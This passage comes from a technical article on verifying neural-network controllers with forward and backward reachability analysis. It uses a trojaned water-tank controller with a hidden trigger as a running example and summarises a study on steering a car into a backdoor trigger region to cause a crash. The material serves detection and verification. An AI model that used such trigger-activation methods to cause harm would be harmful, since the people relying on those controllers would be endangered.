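Here a and b are dependent factors, which can appear in several terms and so represent how the coordinates vary together. The factor c appears in only one term, and factors like it typically represent approximation errors that the tool does not need to track in detail.

A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. In reachability analysis, the polynomial's variables are usually the starting state and the time, so the model approximates each reachable state as a function of where the run began. Wang and colleagues distinguish Taylor models from methods that describe only the range of the reachable states. They include polynomial zonotopes in the second group because their variables, called factors, do not represent the starting state. Polynomial zonotopes still preserve the dependence between state and command that interval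 arithmetic loses.

### Bounding the network's output

Most of the work in a control step is finding the set of commands U. Many controllers use ReLU neurons, which output their input z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If z is positive over the whole input set, the neuron always outputs z, and if z is negative over the whole set, it always outputs 0. A neuron whose input can have either sign is called unstable.

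A tool can handle an unstable neuron exactly by treating the two signs as separate cases. For a network with v neurons, this can produce 2ᵛ sets, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons. Most tools therefore enclose the neuron's output between simpler functions.

CROWN, a method that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, uses straight lines. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the bounds for an unstable neuron whose input lies between l < 0 and h > 0:

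αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

Two ReLU neurons are enough to build the tank's normal controller:

u = ReLU(0.2(r − x)) − ReLU(0.2(x − r))

With x in [4, 6] and r in [3, 4], the level is never below the setpoint. Both neurons are stable and the linear bounds are exact. With x in [2, 4] and the same setpoints, both neurons are unstable. Writing z for 0.2(r − x), which now lies between −0.2 and 0.4, and choosing α = 1 for the first neuron and α = 0 for the second gives

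z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.667z + 0.133

0 ≤ ReLU(−z) ≤ −0.333z + 0.133

Subtracting the second neuron from the first bounds the command:

1.333z − 0.133 ≤ u ≤ 0.667z + 0.133

These bounds still contain z, and therefore x and r. Adding x and taking the extremes over the box puts the next level in [2.13, 4.13]. The exact set is [2.2, 4.0], and interval arithmetic gives [1.8, 4.4]. The linear bounds therefore remove most of the error in interval arithmetic.

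For a deep network, the tool works backward from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons.
2. Replace each neuron by one of its two lines. For an upper bound on the output, use the upper line where the neuron's weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative.
3. Write each neuron's input in terms of the layer before, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then find the largest value over the input box.

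A lower bound is computed the same way, with the lines swapped. Each pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. The tool also needs l and h for every neuron, and it can find them by running the same procedure with that neuron as the output. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes α by gradient descent to tighten the bounds.

#### Smooth neurons and curved enclosures

Some controllers use tanh neurons, which have an S-shaped response between −1 and 1. A zonotope-based tool can enclose a tanh between two parallel lines whose slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends of the input interval. For an input z between −1 and 1, the lines are 0.42z ± 0.34. The margin shrinks to ±0.17 for inputs from 0 to 1, and to ±0.03 for inputs from 0 to 0.5. Splitting works mainly because smaller input sets give much tighter enclosures.

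Curves can fit a ReLU more closely than lines. Two parallel lines that enclose a ReLU for inputs from −1 to 1 must be at least 0.5 apart. Kochdumper and colleagues use the quadratic 0.25(z + 1)², which is never below the ReLU and at most 0.25 above it. POLAR-Express uses Bernstein polynomials, which are weighted averages of a function's values at evenly spaced points. On this interval, the degree 2 Bernstein polynomial is the same quadratic, and degree 4 reduces the largest error to 0.19.

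A closer fit to one neuron doesn't always give a tighter bound on the network. Wang and colleagues compare two cubic approximations of a sigmoid, another S-shaped function. The first had an error interval 0.00027 wide and the second 0.00048. Combining each with the uncertainty from the previous layer reversed the order, giving widths of 0.094 and 0.051. POLAR-Express therefore tries two kinds of polynomial for such neurons and chooses between them only after this combination.

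### How errors grow from step to step

The set at the end of one control step is the input to the next, so any excess carries over. Everett notes that loose bounds on the network's output compound as time advances. The normal tank shows how quickly this can happen. Starting from x in [4, 6] and r in [3, 4], with the setpoint constant during each run, the levels are:

| Control steps | Exact set (m) | Interval arithmetic (m) |
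|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 to 5.60 | 3.40 to 6.00 |
| 2 | 3.64 to 5.28 | 2.80 to 6.12 |
| 4 | 3.41 to 4.82 | 1.50 to 6.72 |
| 8 | 3.17 to 4.34 | −2.20 to 9.70 |

The true set shrinks because the controller moves every level toward its setpoint. Interval arithmetic misses this effect because it pairs the lowest level with the most negative command and the highest level with the most positive one, so its set grows by more than 20 percent at each step. After eight steps, the computed set for a safe tank includes negative levels and levels above 9 m. The zonotope stays exact because it keeps the factors a and b from the starting box.

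A wrapping error arises when a tool encloses a tilted set in an upright box. If the plant rotates a square of states by 45 degrees, the box around it is about 1.41 times as wide as the square. After eight such rotations, the true set is back in its original position, but a tool that draws a new box after each rotation ends with one 16 times as wide. Akinwande and colleagues say this is probably why their tool CLIPPER, which uses boxes, did worse than CORA on benchmarks in which a vehicle turns.

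Wrapping also affects Taylor models, because their error terms are boxes. POLAR-Express reduces wrapping by storing the error box together with the matrices that transform it. It multiplies the matrices first and computes an axis-aligned box only when it needs one.

The same idea works across control steps. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish concrete reachability, which computes a new box after every step, from symbolic reachability, which expresses each later state through linear bounds in the starting state. CLIPPER uses the concrete version by default and the symbolic one at steps where the safety check fails. Even then, it needs the concrete boxes, because the lines that bound each neuron's output depend on the range of its input.

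Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, treat all the steps up to the horizon as one large calculation. They note that this gives tighter sets than working one step at a time but needs more computation. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, similarly preserve linear or polynomial dependencies between the network and the plant.

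### Splitting the initial set

If a bound is too loose, a tool can cut the box and analyze the pieces separately. Everett calls the part that chooses the cuts the partitioner, and the part that moves each piece through the network the propagator. The usual algorithm is branch and bound:

1. Put the whole initial box on a list.
2. Take a box from the list and compute its reachable set. If the set avoids the unsafe states, discard the box as safe.
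3. Otherwise, look for a violating run that starts in the box. If there is one, stop and report it.
4. If there is none, cut the box in two and put both halves on the list.
5. Stop when the list is empty or the time runs out.

In the tank example, the box with x in [4, 6] and r in [3, 4] has a computed upper limit of 10.2 m, so the tool has to cut it. The trigger region is x in [5.0, 5.1] and r in [3.0, 3.1]. Five halvings of the level lead to a piece inside the trigger's range of levels:

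[4, 6] → [5, 6] → [5, 5.5] → [5, 5.25] → [5, 5.125] → [5, 5.0625]

Four halvings of the setpoint do the same for r:

[3, 4] → [3, 3.5] → [3, 3.25] → [3, 3.125] → [3, 3.0625]

After these nine halvings, every point in the remaining box triggers the hidden rule. The next water level from any of these points is between 9.2 and 9.2625 m, so the whole computed set is unsafe and the violation is certain. The tank's numbers happen to align well with the cuts, but a trigger of this size anywhere in the original box would need at most eleven halvings.

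Each of the nine halvings also leaves a second piece. If each shared edge belongs only to the upper piece, seven of these nine pieces contain none of the trigger region. Their computed levels stay at or below 6 m, so the tool discards them at once. The other two contain part of the trigger region. Following this one branch requires computing bounds on 19 boxes, including the original.

This count assumes that the bounds on the network are tight enough away from the trigger for the tool to clear the rest of the space in large pieces. If the bounds are so loose that the tool can't clear any box until it has been halved nine times, it has to split every leftover piece as well, which produces 512 small boxes at the last level and 1,023 boxes in total. Each further variable that needs five halvings multiplies the number of small boxes by 32.

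#### Choosing where to cut

The simplest rule halves the longest side of the box. Li and colleagues also describe a rule that multiplies each side's length by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and cuts the side with the largest product. For the normal tank, the next level is 0.8x + 0.2r. The products are 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for the level and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the setpoint, so this rule cuts the level first.

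Everett describes a simulation-guided partitioner that runs random inputs through the network and records the range of the outputs. It then bounds the network's outputs for each piece of the input set and splits a piece further only if its bounds extend beyond the sampled range.

This helps with triggers, although Everett's tutorial does not discuss them. If every sample misses the tank's trigger, the sampled commands stay between −0.6 and 0. But a sound bound must include the hidden command from the start, so any piece that contains the trigger has an upper bound of at least 4.2, and the partitioner keeps cutting it until the pieces reach their minimum size. A robustness-guided search gets no sign of a trigger from runs that miss it.

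CLIPPER can also split a set of states partway through the run, or fix the sign of an unstable neuron's input. Akinwande and colleagues compared splitting at any step with splitting only the initial set, allowing 96 pieces in both cases. On two benchmarks, splitting later sets as well gave a moderate gain. It reduced the volume of the final sets by factors of 1.4 and 1.7 but took 25 and 15 percent longer.

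### Verified, falsified or unknown

A reachability tool reports one of three verdicts. "Verified" means the computed sets satisfy the requirement, so every run in the loop model does too. "Falsified" means the tool has found a run that violates the requirement. "Unknown" means the tool has established neither.

Both safe and unsafe loops can produce an unknown verdict. The verdict is unknown for the trojaned tank's set of [3.4, 10.2], which contains a real violation, and also for the normal tank's set after eight steps, which reaches 9.70 m although no violation exists. A tester should therefore respond to "unknown" by splitting further or searching harder, and should not take it as evidence of tampering.

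Simulation and set computation complement each other. The α,β-CROWN verifier that Li and colleagues describe first runs gradient descent from many points to look for a violation, since a set computation would waste time on a controller with an obvious fault. If it finds none, it computes bounds on the whole box, and if those are inconclusive, it starts branch and bound.

It also searches for violations inside each piece as the pieces shrink. This works for the tank, where flat robustness makes ordinary falsification fail, because the bounds have narrowed down where to look. If the tool simulates only the midpoint of each box, it finds the trigger after seven halvings, at x = 5.0625 and r = 3.0625, two halvings before the bounds alone confirm it.

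A run that barely crosses the limit may do so only because of rounding error. JuliaReach, like CORA, therefore confirms violating runs with a set computation, but JuliaReach's users choose the starting point.

### How the tools developed

Early tools combined existing software for analyzing networks with existing software for analyzing plants. Verisig (2018) converted a network with sigmoid or tanh neurons into a hybrid automaton, a model that combines continuous motion with discrete switches, and passed it to the plant analyzer Flow*. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that every neuron added a variable to the model, which slowed the analysis. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, says these early approaches often had large over-approximation errors.

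NNV (2020) uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow linear inequalities between the factors. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues explain in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) that NNV can compute a ReLU network's output set exactly or over-approximate it. NNV uses CORA for nonlinear plants. In a closed loop, the number of exact sets grows quickly because each unstable neuron can split a set in two. Early methods therefore merged the pieces between steps, which reintroduced over-approximation.

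Verisig 2.0 replaced the automaton with Taylor models that pass through the network layer by layer. POLAR (2022) added Bernstein polynomials, which also work for ReLU neurons. Kochdumper and colleagues found that the error terms in both tools grew rapidly. POLAR-Express, POLAR's successor, added a tighter and faster enclosure for ReLU neurons and parallel computation within each layer. Kochdumper's team reported that polynomial zonotopes were faster than earlier tools on all but two benchmarks, and Wang's team later reported that POLAR-Express did better than six other tools, including CORA. Each team tested its own method, so these results do not establish a general ranking.

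#### Four current tools

Sasaki and colleagues describe the four tools in the 2026 verification competition.

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. The state and the command share factors, so the tool preserves the dependency between them when it applies the plant equations. It can also automatically refine its approximation of individual neurons.

CROWN-Reach bounds the network with CROWN's lines and the plant with Taylor models from Flow*, then combines the two symbolically. The network calculation runs on graphics processors, which makes it practical to analyze many pieces of the initial set in parallel. The number of pieces needed depends strongly on how the controller was trained. For a robot that drives around an obstacle, CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces with an ordinary controller and 25 with one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

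JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but zonotopes for the network. It has to convert between the two at each control step, and Kochdumper and colleagues note that enclosing a Taylor model in a zonotope loses dependencies. JuliaReach users compensate by splitting the initial set.

immrax turns the loop into a larger system whose variables are the bounds themselves. In its simplest form, a plant with six state variables becomes a system with twelve, a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and one simulated trajectory of that system encloses all trajectories of the original. If the tank's level changed continuously according to x' = 0.2(r − x), for example, its lower bound would follow the equation with r = 3 and its upper bound would follow it with r = 4. A second version of immrax uses polytopes, sets with flat faces in any direction, which fit tilted sets better than boxes.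 Both versions assume that the network updates its command continuously instead of holding it for a control step.

### What a proof covers

A "verified" verdict is a mathematical result about one network with fixed weights, one initial set, one plant model, one horizon and one requirement. Within those limits it covers every run, however unlikely, so unlike a bound from random tests, it also holds against an attacker who can choose the starting state.

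The initial set has to include every input an attacker might use. A proof that covers only setpoints between 4 and 8 m would be correct for the trojaned tank, even though the controller still contains the hidden rule. Tools sometimes succeed only after the analyst shrinks the set. CORA's positive result for a cart that balances a pole covers 40 percent of the original width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6 percent of the original volume.

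The plant model can change the verdict even if the network stays the same. One benchmark requires a pendulum's angle to be between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 s to 1 s after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a network that issues a new command every 0.05 s. When the network updates continuously, as in immrax, a simulated run from one corner of the initial set is still outside the limit at 0.5 s. The requirement also fails in the version used by Akinwande and colleagues, which replaces the pendulum's continuous motion with a straight-line approximation at each step. If small modeling choices can reverse a proof about the model, it is weak evidence about the real plant.

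Nath and colleagues also assume a known limit on the disturbance at each step, so their proof doesn't cover a stronger gust or a larger sensor error. Their motion planners have millions of parameters, but set-based tools handle only a few hundred neurons, so the researchers fix one plan at a time and verify a controller of at most 100 neurons that follows it. The result covers the robot's motion along that plan, but not the planner that produced it.

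Reachability analysis usually proves safety only up to the horizon. However, if the computed set after one step lies inside the initial set, the same argument applies at every later step. For the normal tank, levels from 0 to 8.5 m lead to levels from 0.4 to 8.4 m, so one step of exact calculation proves safety for all time. Interval arithmetic gives −1.3 to 10.1 m for the same step, which is too wide to prove this. Wang and colleagues note that such sets remain hard to find for nonlinear loops with many state variables.

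A proof also covers only the stated requirement. A proof that the tank's level never exceeds 9 m does not rule out a hidden command that is too weak to cause an overflow. Ruling that out takes a separate proof of a requirement on the command itself, such as the jump limit.

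## Working backward from the unsafe set

Forward analysis has to follow the whole initial set, although very few of its states may lead to danger. Backward analysis starts from a target set, here the unsafe set, and finds every state from which the loop can enter it. These states form the backward reachable set. If none of them is in the initial set, the loop is safe up to the horizon. A trigger that causes a violation must lie inside the backward reachable set, so a tester does not need to guess where it is.

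### Which commands the calculation allows

*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) defines the backreachable set as the states from which some permitted command leads to the target, and the backprojection set as the states from which the given network's command leads there. Other methods compute the states from which every permitted command leads to the target, so that no controller could avoid it.

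The three sets can differ enormously. Suppose the pump and drain of the fictional water tank can change the level by anything from −1.3 to +4.2 m in one control step, the lowest and highest commands that the trojaned controller gives. For present levels up to 8.5 m, these states lead to a level above 9 m in one step:

| Condition | States of the trojaned tank |
|---|---|
| Some permitted command leads there | Levels above 4.8 m, with any setpoint |
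| The given controller leads there | Levels of 5.0 to 5.1 m, with setpoints of 3.0 to 3.1 m |
| Every permitted command leads there | None |

The backreachable set covers 44 percent of the controller's input space. It depends only on the plant and the command limits, so it is the same for the normal and trojaned tanks and does not indicate tampering. The backprojection set is empty for the normal tank and equals the trigger region for the trojaned one.

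That equality is exact, because the normal command never leads above 8.4 m and every state in the trigger region leads above 9 m.

For the second step back, the trigger region becomes the target. The setpoint r does not change during a run, so it must already be between 3.0 and 3.1 m, and the next level must be between 5.0 and 5.1 m. With r = 3.05, this means

5.0 ≤ 0.8x + 0.61 ≤ 5.1

which adds levels of about 5.49 to 5.61 m. Three more steps back add the remaining bands of levels from which a run drops into the trigger region, the highest of which ends at 8.05 m. Another step would require a level of at least 8.9 m for any setpoint in the trigger's range, which is outside the initial set. The calculation therefore ends there, and it settles the question for every horizon: a run overflows within five control steps or never.

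### Why a network is hard to run backward

A linear plant is often easy to run backward by inverting a matrix, but a network usually has no inverse. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 for every input of 0 or less, so an output of 0 does not determine the input. The weights of a layer can also merge different inputs into the same output. For example, the tank's normal controller gives a command of −0.4 m whenever the level is 2 m above the setpoint, so the command alone does not determine the level or the setpoint.

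Rober and colleagues avoid inverting the network by using tools that only run it forward:

1. Ignore the network and use the command limits to find a box that contains the backreachable set.
2. Bound the network's command over that box between two linear functions of the state, using CROWN.
3. For each state variable, find the lowest and highest values for which the state is in the box, the command is between its bounds and the next state is in the target. These values define a smaller box that contains the backprojection set.
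4. Use the smaller box as the target for the step before, and repeat.

If the plant is linear, each search in the third step is a linear program, a minimization with only linear conditions, which computers solve quickly. Rober and colleagues prove that the computed box always contains the true backprojection set. The box can also contain states outside that set, so an overlap with the initial set can be a false alarm.

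The boxes are one source of false alarms. The tank's second set is slightly slanted because a higher setpoint requires a lower level, so the smallest upright box around it, which runs from 5.475 to 5.625 m, is 20 percent larger than the set. Each linear program can limit the growth of such errors by including the conditions for all later steps instead of only the latest box. On a test with two state variables, this reduced the excess area from 24.5 to 4.7 times the area of the tightest possible box, in about the same computing time.

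#### Cutting the sets into pieces

As in forward analysis, splitting the backreachable box into pieces tightens the bounds. In the tank example, if a piece lies entirely outside the trigger region, none of its states lead above 9 m. If the bounds are tight enough, the linear program for that piece has no solution, and the tool discards the piece.

Rober and colleagues use simulation to choose the cuts. They sample states from the backreachable box, keep those that lead to the target and draw a rectangle around them. Cutting inside this rectangle is pointless because the final box must contain it, so the method cuts the pieces furthest from it. If every sample misses a narrow trigger, the method may choose poor cuts, but as with forward splitting, it still cannot discard the piece that contains the trigger.

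They tested this on a linear model of a quadrotor with six state variables and an obstacle in its way. Cutting every variable's range into five equal parts gave 15,625 pieces and took 1,365 s, down from 3,796 s before two software improvements. Guided cutting, with a budget of 750 pieces, took 28 s. The computed one-step set lay entirely inside the obstacle region, so no state outside that region leads into it, and the proof holds for any time horizon.

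*A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) explains why some error remains when a tool cuts only the backreachable set, however finely it cuts. These cuts tighten the bounds on the network at the current step, but the bounds for later steps still have to hold over the whole of each later set. The paper's method also cuts the target set and works backward from each piece separately, which keeps the later sets small. For the same computing time, using both kinds of cut reduced the error by nearly a factor of ten.

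#### A fault that nobody planted

Backward analysis works well when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. From starting positions directly in front of the obstacle, some paths lead above it and others below. A forward tool that uses one convex set per step must cover both routes and the obstacle between them, so it reports a possible collision. Rober and colleagues worked backward from the obstacle. The sets of states that could lead to a collision stayed close to the obstacle and never touched the initial set, which proved the control loop safe. This took 2.0 s, compared with 0.5 s for the inconclusive forward analysis.

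They then switched to a nonlinear model of the robot and a new network that commands its speed and heading. The closed loop was still safe when the robot started in the initial set on the left, but the backward sets extended far to the right of the obstacle, where the robot should have been driving away.

The cause was the way the network represented angles. Headings ran from 0 to 2π radians, and both ends of that range point right. The network had learned headings near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. Because the output of a ReLU network changes continuously, it passes through π somewhere between the two, which points the robot left, straight at the obstacle. If the headings had run from −π to π, the faulty region would have been on the left, and the robot could have started inside it. The shape of the backward sets led the researchers to this accidental case of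 hidden unsafe behavior.

### Exact encodings and FABRIC

The nonlinear robot needed a mixed-integer linear program, which also allows variables restricted to 0 or 1. One such variable for each unstable ReLU neuron records whether the neuron is on, so the program represents the network exactly. Piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds replace the plant's nonlinear functions. The computed set still contains the true one, but the solver may have to search a very large number of on-off combinations.

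Hybrid zonotopes encode the on-off choices as part of the set. They have the continuous factors of an ordinary zonotope, binary factors that can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that connect the factors. A hybrid zonotope can therefore represent separate pieces, such as the two bands of levels that the trojaned tank can reach in one step, without including the gap between them. For a ReLU network and a linear plant, it can represent the backward set exactly. The difficulty is again the number of combinations, since each binary factor can double the number of pieces.

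#### Meeting in the middle

A verifier can combine forward and backward analysis. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, March 2026) divides the horizon into F forward steps and B backward steps. To prove that the loop avoids the unsafe set, FABRIC checks that no forward set touches it and that the last forward set touches no backward set.

On the trojaned tank with r = 3.05, starting levels of 6.5 to 6.8 m lead to levels of 5.81 to 6.05 m after one step. Two backward steps from the unsafe set give two bands, 5.0 to 5.1 m and 5.49 to 5.61 m. The forward range overlaps neither band, so the tank cannot overflow within three steps from these starting levels. Starting levels of 6.1 to 6.2 m lead to 5.49 to 5.57 m after one step, which is inside the second band.

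FABRIC can also prove that the loop reaches a goal, but this needs a different kind of backward set. To prove avoidance, the tool computes a set that contains every state from which some disturbance could drive the loop into the unsafe set, and possibly some other states. To prove that the loop reaches a goal, it includes only states from which the loop gets there under every disturbance. This set may omit some valid states, but wrongly including a state would produce a false proof.

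The method of Rober and colleagues needs limits on the commands to start. FABRIC starts from the whole operating domain and solves a mixed-integer program for a box around the "may" set. It then uses this box as the new domain, where its approximations are tighter, and repeats the calculation until the box almost stops shrinking. On a rotating body with six state variables, the final box had less than 1/2,900 of the volume given by the earlier mixed-integer method, partly because that method often ran out of time and returned loose bounds.

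Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with forward analysis alone on three benchmarks adapted from the verification competition. They trained their own controllers in three sizes. The table gives times in seconds for the largest controllers.

| Benchmark | Forward + backward steps | Forward alone | FABRIC, avoid | FABRIC, reach a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (TORA) | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
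| Car (Unicycle) | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Rotating body (Attitude) | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

A single forward run checks both requirements, whereas FABRIC needs a separate run for each. For the car, the two runs together were still 3.7 times faster than forward analysis. For the rotating body, they took about twice as long, although checking avoidance alone would take 42 percent less time than forward analysis. On the cart, forward analysis was so quick that the backward steps only added work. The researchers divided the steps between forward and backward analysis by hand, and a better division might change these results.

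None of the controllers had a trigger. The backward calculation would include any trigger that leads to the unsafe set, because the computed box must contain every state that leads there. But if a controller had two triggers far apart, a single box around both would also contain the states between them. The tool would then need to split the domain to avoid false alarms.

### Rounding the state to a grid

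Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, changed the controller slightly so that they could run the loop backward without bounding the network. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its early neural version uses 45 small networks. Each second, one of them advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn.

Their method rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before the network reads it. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same advisory, so the controller behaves like a large lookup table. Working backward takes these steps:

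1. Divide the unsafe set, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude, into small pieces.
2. For each piece, assume that a particular advisory led there and run the plant back by one second. For a fixed turn rate, the plant is linear and this step is exact.
3. Run the networks on every grid cell that overlaps the result. Keep the cells where the advisory is the assumed one.
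4. Repeat from those cells until none are left or one lies beyond 60,760 feet, the range at which the system switches on.
5. If the search gets that far out, take a starting state from the cell and replay the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the replay is safe, halve a grid spacing and start again.

The method only needs to run the networks, so their size and architecture matter little. The number of grid cells limits it to controllers with few inputs.

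Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight and a drone that follows every advisory immediately. Even so, the search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the original networks also led to a near miss. In one case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near miss, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause, so here too the representation of angles may have created a fault.

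Random simulation was much less effective at finding near misses. With both aircraft at the same altitude throughout, about one run in 88,000 ended in a near miss. When the tester also had to pick the right time for the aircraft to reach the same altitude, the rate fell to about one in 21 million. In 150 million runs of this second kind, the fastest drone in a near miss was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a near miss with a drone flying at 964 feet per second.

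For drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. That proof does not cover the original networks. The tank example shows how a rounded system can be safe when the original is not. If the controller receives the midpoint of a 25 cm cell instead of the actual level, it can read 4.875 or 5.125 m but never a level between 5.0 and 5.1 m, so the hidden rule never applies.

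The proof applies to the deployed controller if the operator keeps the rounding. With 10 cm cells, however, the inputs round to 5.05 and 3.05 m, and the trigger still works. Rounding removes a trigger only if no grid value falls inside it, and the operator needs the backward calculation to establish that.

### Value functions

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability gives every state a number instead of deciding only whether it belongs to a set. It starts with a margin l(x), which is positive outside the unsafe set and zero or negative inside it. For the tank, l(x) = 9 − x. The value V(x, k) is the lowest margin on a run that is in state x at step k and continues to the horizon K. For a fixed controller without disturbances,

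V(x, K) = l(x)

V(x, k) = min(l(x), V(x⁺, k + 1))

where x⁺ is the state after x. The backward reachable set contains the states with V ≤ 0. V is also the robustness of the requirement to stay out of the unsafe set, calculated for all states together.

With one step left, a tank at 5.05 m with r = 3.05 has a margin of 3.95 m now and −0.25 m after the hidden command, so V = −0.25. With two steps left, a tank at 5.5 m moves to 5.01 m and then to 9.21 m, so V = −0.21. Negative values spread backward from the violation along the paths that lead to it, so the flat robustness around the trigger, which defeats falsification, does not hinder this method.

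If a controller can choose the command u and an adversary the disturbance d, the second line becomes

V(x, k) = min(l(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d), k + 1))

where f gives the next state. V ≤ 0 now means that even the best command cannot guarantee safety. A trojaned controller can misbehave in states that a good controller would handle easily, so a tester has to replace the maximum over u with the network's actual command.

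#### The cost of a grid

Classical solvers store V on a grid of states. At 100 points per variable, a grid over three variables has a million points, and a grid over six has a trillion. *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts the practical limit for nonlinear systems at about five variables.

Within that limit, grids can give tight results. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) checks a simulated rover whose estimate of its position and heading may be wrong. It uses α,β-CROWN to bound the network's command over every permitted error, then solves for V assuming the worst command within those bounds. The bounds make the result conservative but preserve the guarantee, up to the accuracy of the grid solver.

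Lin and colleagues compared their backward sets with those of NNV for a rover with three state variables. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as theirs after 0.5 s and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 s, because NNV draws a new box at every step and their grid method does not. They also tested a conventional controller with 10,000 random runs from every grid state. Those runs missed many of the unsafe states that the value function identified.

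A solver that evaluates the command only at grid points could miss a trigger narrower than the grid spacing. In the comparison with NNV, the command bounds allowed for position errors of 0.5 m, and the grid points were at most about 0.2 m apart. Neighboring bounds therefore overlapped in position, and they also overlapped in heading, so they covered any trigger between the points. With perfect sensors, the tester would have to widen the bounds deliberately to get this coverage.

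#### Learned value functions

A neural network can learn V without a grid. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) divide the horizon into windows and train the network backward from the last one. The values learned for each window provide the end values for the window before it. In September 2026 they reported results for systems with up to 80 state variables.

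On the 80-variable test, the method wrongly classified about 2.1 percent of the states that cannot reach the target as able to reach it. The researchers could measure this error because the system splits into simple parts with a known solution. A plant of that size whose variables all interact could be much harder to learn.

For a quadrotor with 13 state variables, random runs were used to certify part of the learned safe set. The certificate allows violations from up to 1 percent of that part, with a one-in-ten-billion chance of error. A narrow trigger could fit within that 1 percent. The method also learns its own control policy along with V, so a tester would have to adapt it to judge an existing controller. A smooth learned function could also easily miss a small region of negative values.

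### Which states lead to a known trigger

Backward analysis can also start from a trigger region instead of the unsafe set. Li and colleagues studied a simulated 230 m ring road with one automated car, whose learned controller smooths the traffic. In their scenario, a trojan in the controller makes the car speed up when the traffic is in certain states. An attacker drives the car ahead and wants the automated car to hit it so they can claim insurance.

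The model has three state variables: the speed v of the automated car, the speed w of the car ahead and the gap g between them. With speeds in metres per second and the gap in metres, the trigger region is

g + w − v ≤ 0.5

In these states, an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² is enough to close the gap within about a second. The attacker doesn't know the controller's equations, so Li and colleagues fitted a linear Koopman model to simulation data, using all ten cubic monomials in v, w and g. They then computed a Hamilton–Jacobi value function for this model. The input is the acceleration of the car ahead, so the backward set contains the states from which the attacker can bring about the trigger.

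The researchers drew 1,000 starting states from the sets computed for various time horizons and applied the computed accelerations in the traffic simulator. More than 99 percent of the runs entered the trigger region. The driving need not look suspicious. In one 10 s example, the car ahead decelerated at only 0.07 m/s² and then held its speed.

The trigger region is broad, which makes this success rate less alarming. The region includes every state in which the automated car would hit the car ahead within a second even without speeding up. A trigger that required a narrow combination of speeds and gap could be much harder to reach.

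A defender can use the backward set to identify traffic states the car should avoid, but needs to know that no state outside the set can lead to the trigger. Li and colleagues did not test this. Their 99 percent figure shows that few states inside the computed set were there by mistake, which matters to an attacker. They do show that the model's prediction error stays bounded if the fitted model is stable and its single-step error is bounded. However, the bound is loose, allowing the accumulated error to reach 1,000 times the single-step error in their numerical example, and they do not widen the sets to account for it.

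Li and colleagues suggest training the controller to keep traffic in states from which the trigger cannot be reached, whatever the car ahead does, but they leave this to future work. Related work indicates that backward sets can guide training. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) computed a chain of sets along a planned route, where some permitted command leads from each set to the next. They trained a network to steer a simulated car through the chain and checked it with conformal prediction, which gives a statistical guarantee.

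Mapping the dangerous traffic states requires knowing the trigger. A defender who suspects tampering but does not know the trigger has to start from collisions and work backward, as in the tank example, where the trigger region was the first set to appear. This calculation needs the network itself or a model that reproduces its hidden behavior, because a surrogate fitted only to trigger-free runs would produce an empty set.

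## How coverage falls with more state variables and longer horizons

Working backward settled the water tank's safety for every horizon, but the tank is a very small plant. A quadrotor has twelve state variables, and a controller that balances a pole issues 500 commands in ten seconds. More variables can mean many more pieces to analyze, and more control steps give errors in the computed sets more chances to grow.

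### The 2026 verification results

Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same 64-core server. In the table, V means verified, F means falsified and ? means unknown, and the number after each is the time in seconds. A dash means the report lists no result. The fourth column gives the width of each starting interval.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | Initial set | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
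|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 0.175 and 0.2 | V 4.1 | V 0.6 | F 0.03 | V 4.1 |
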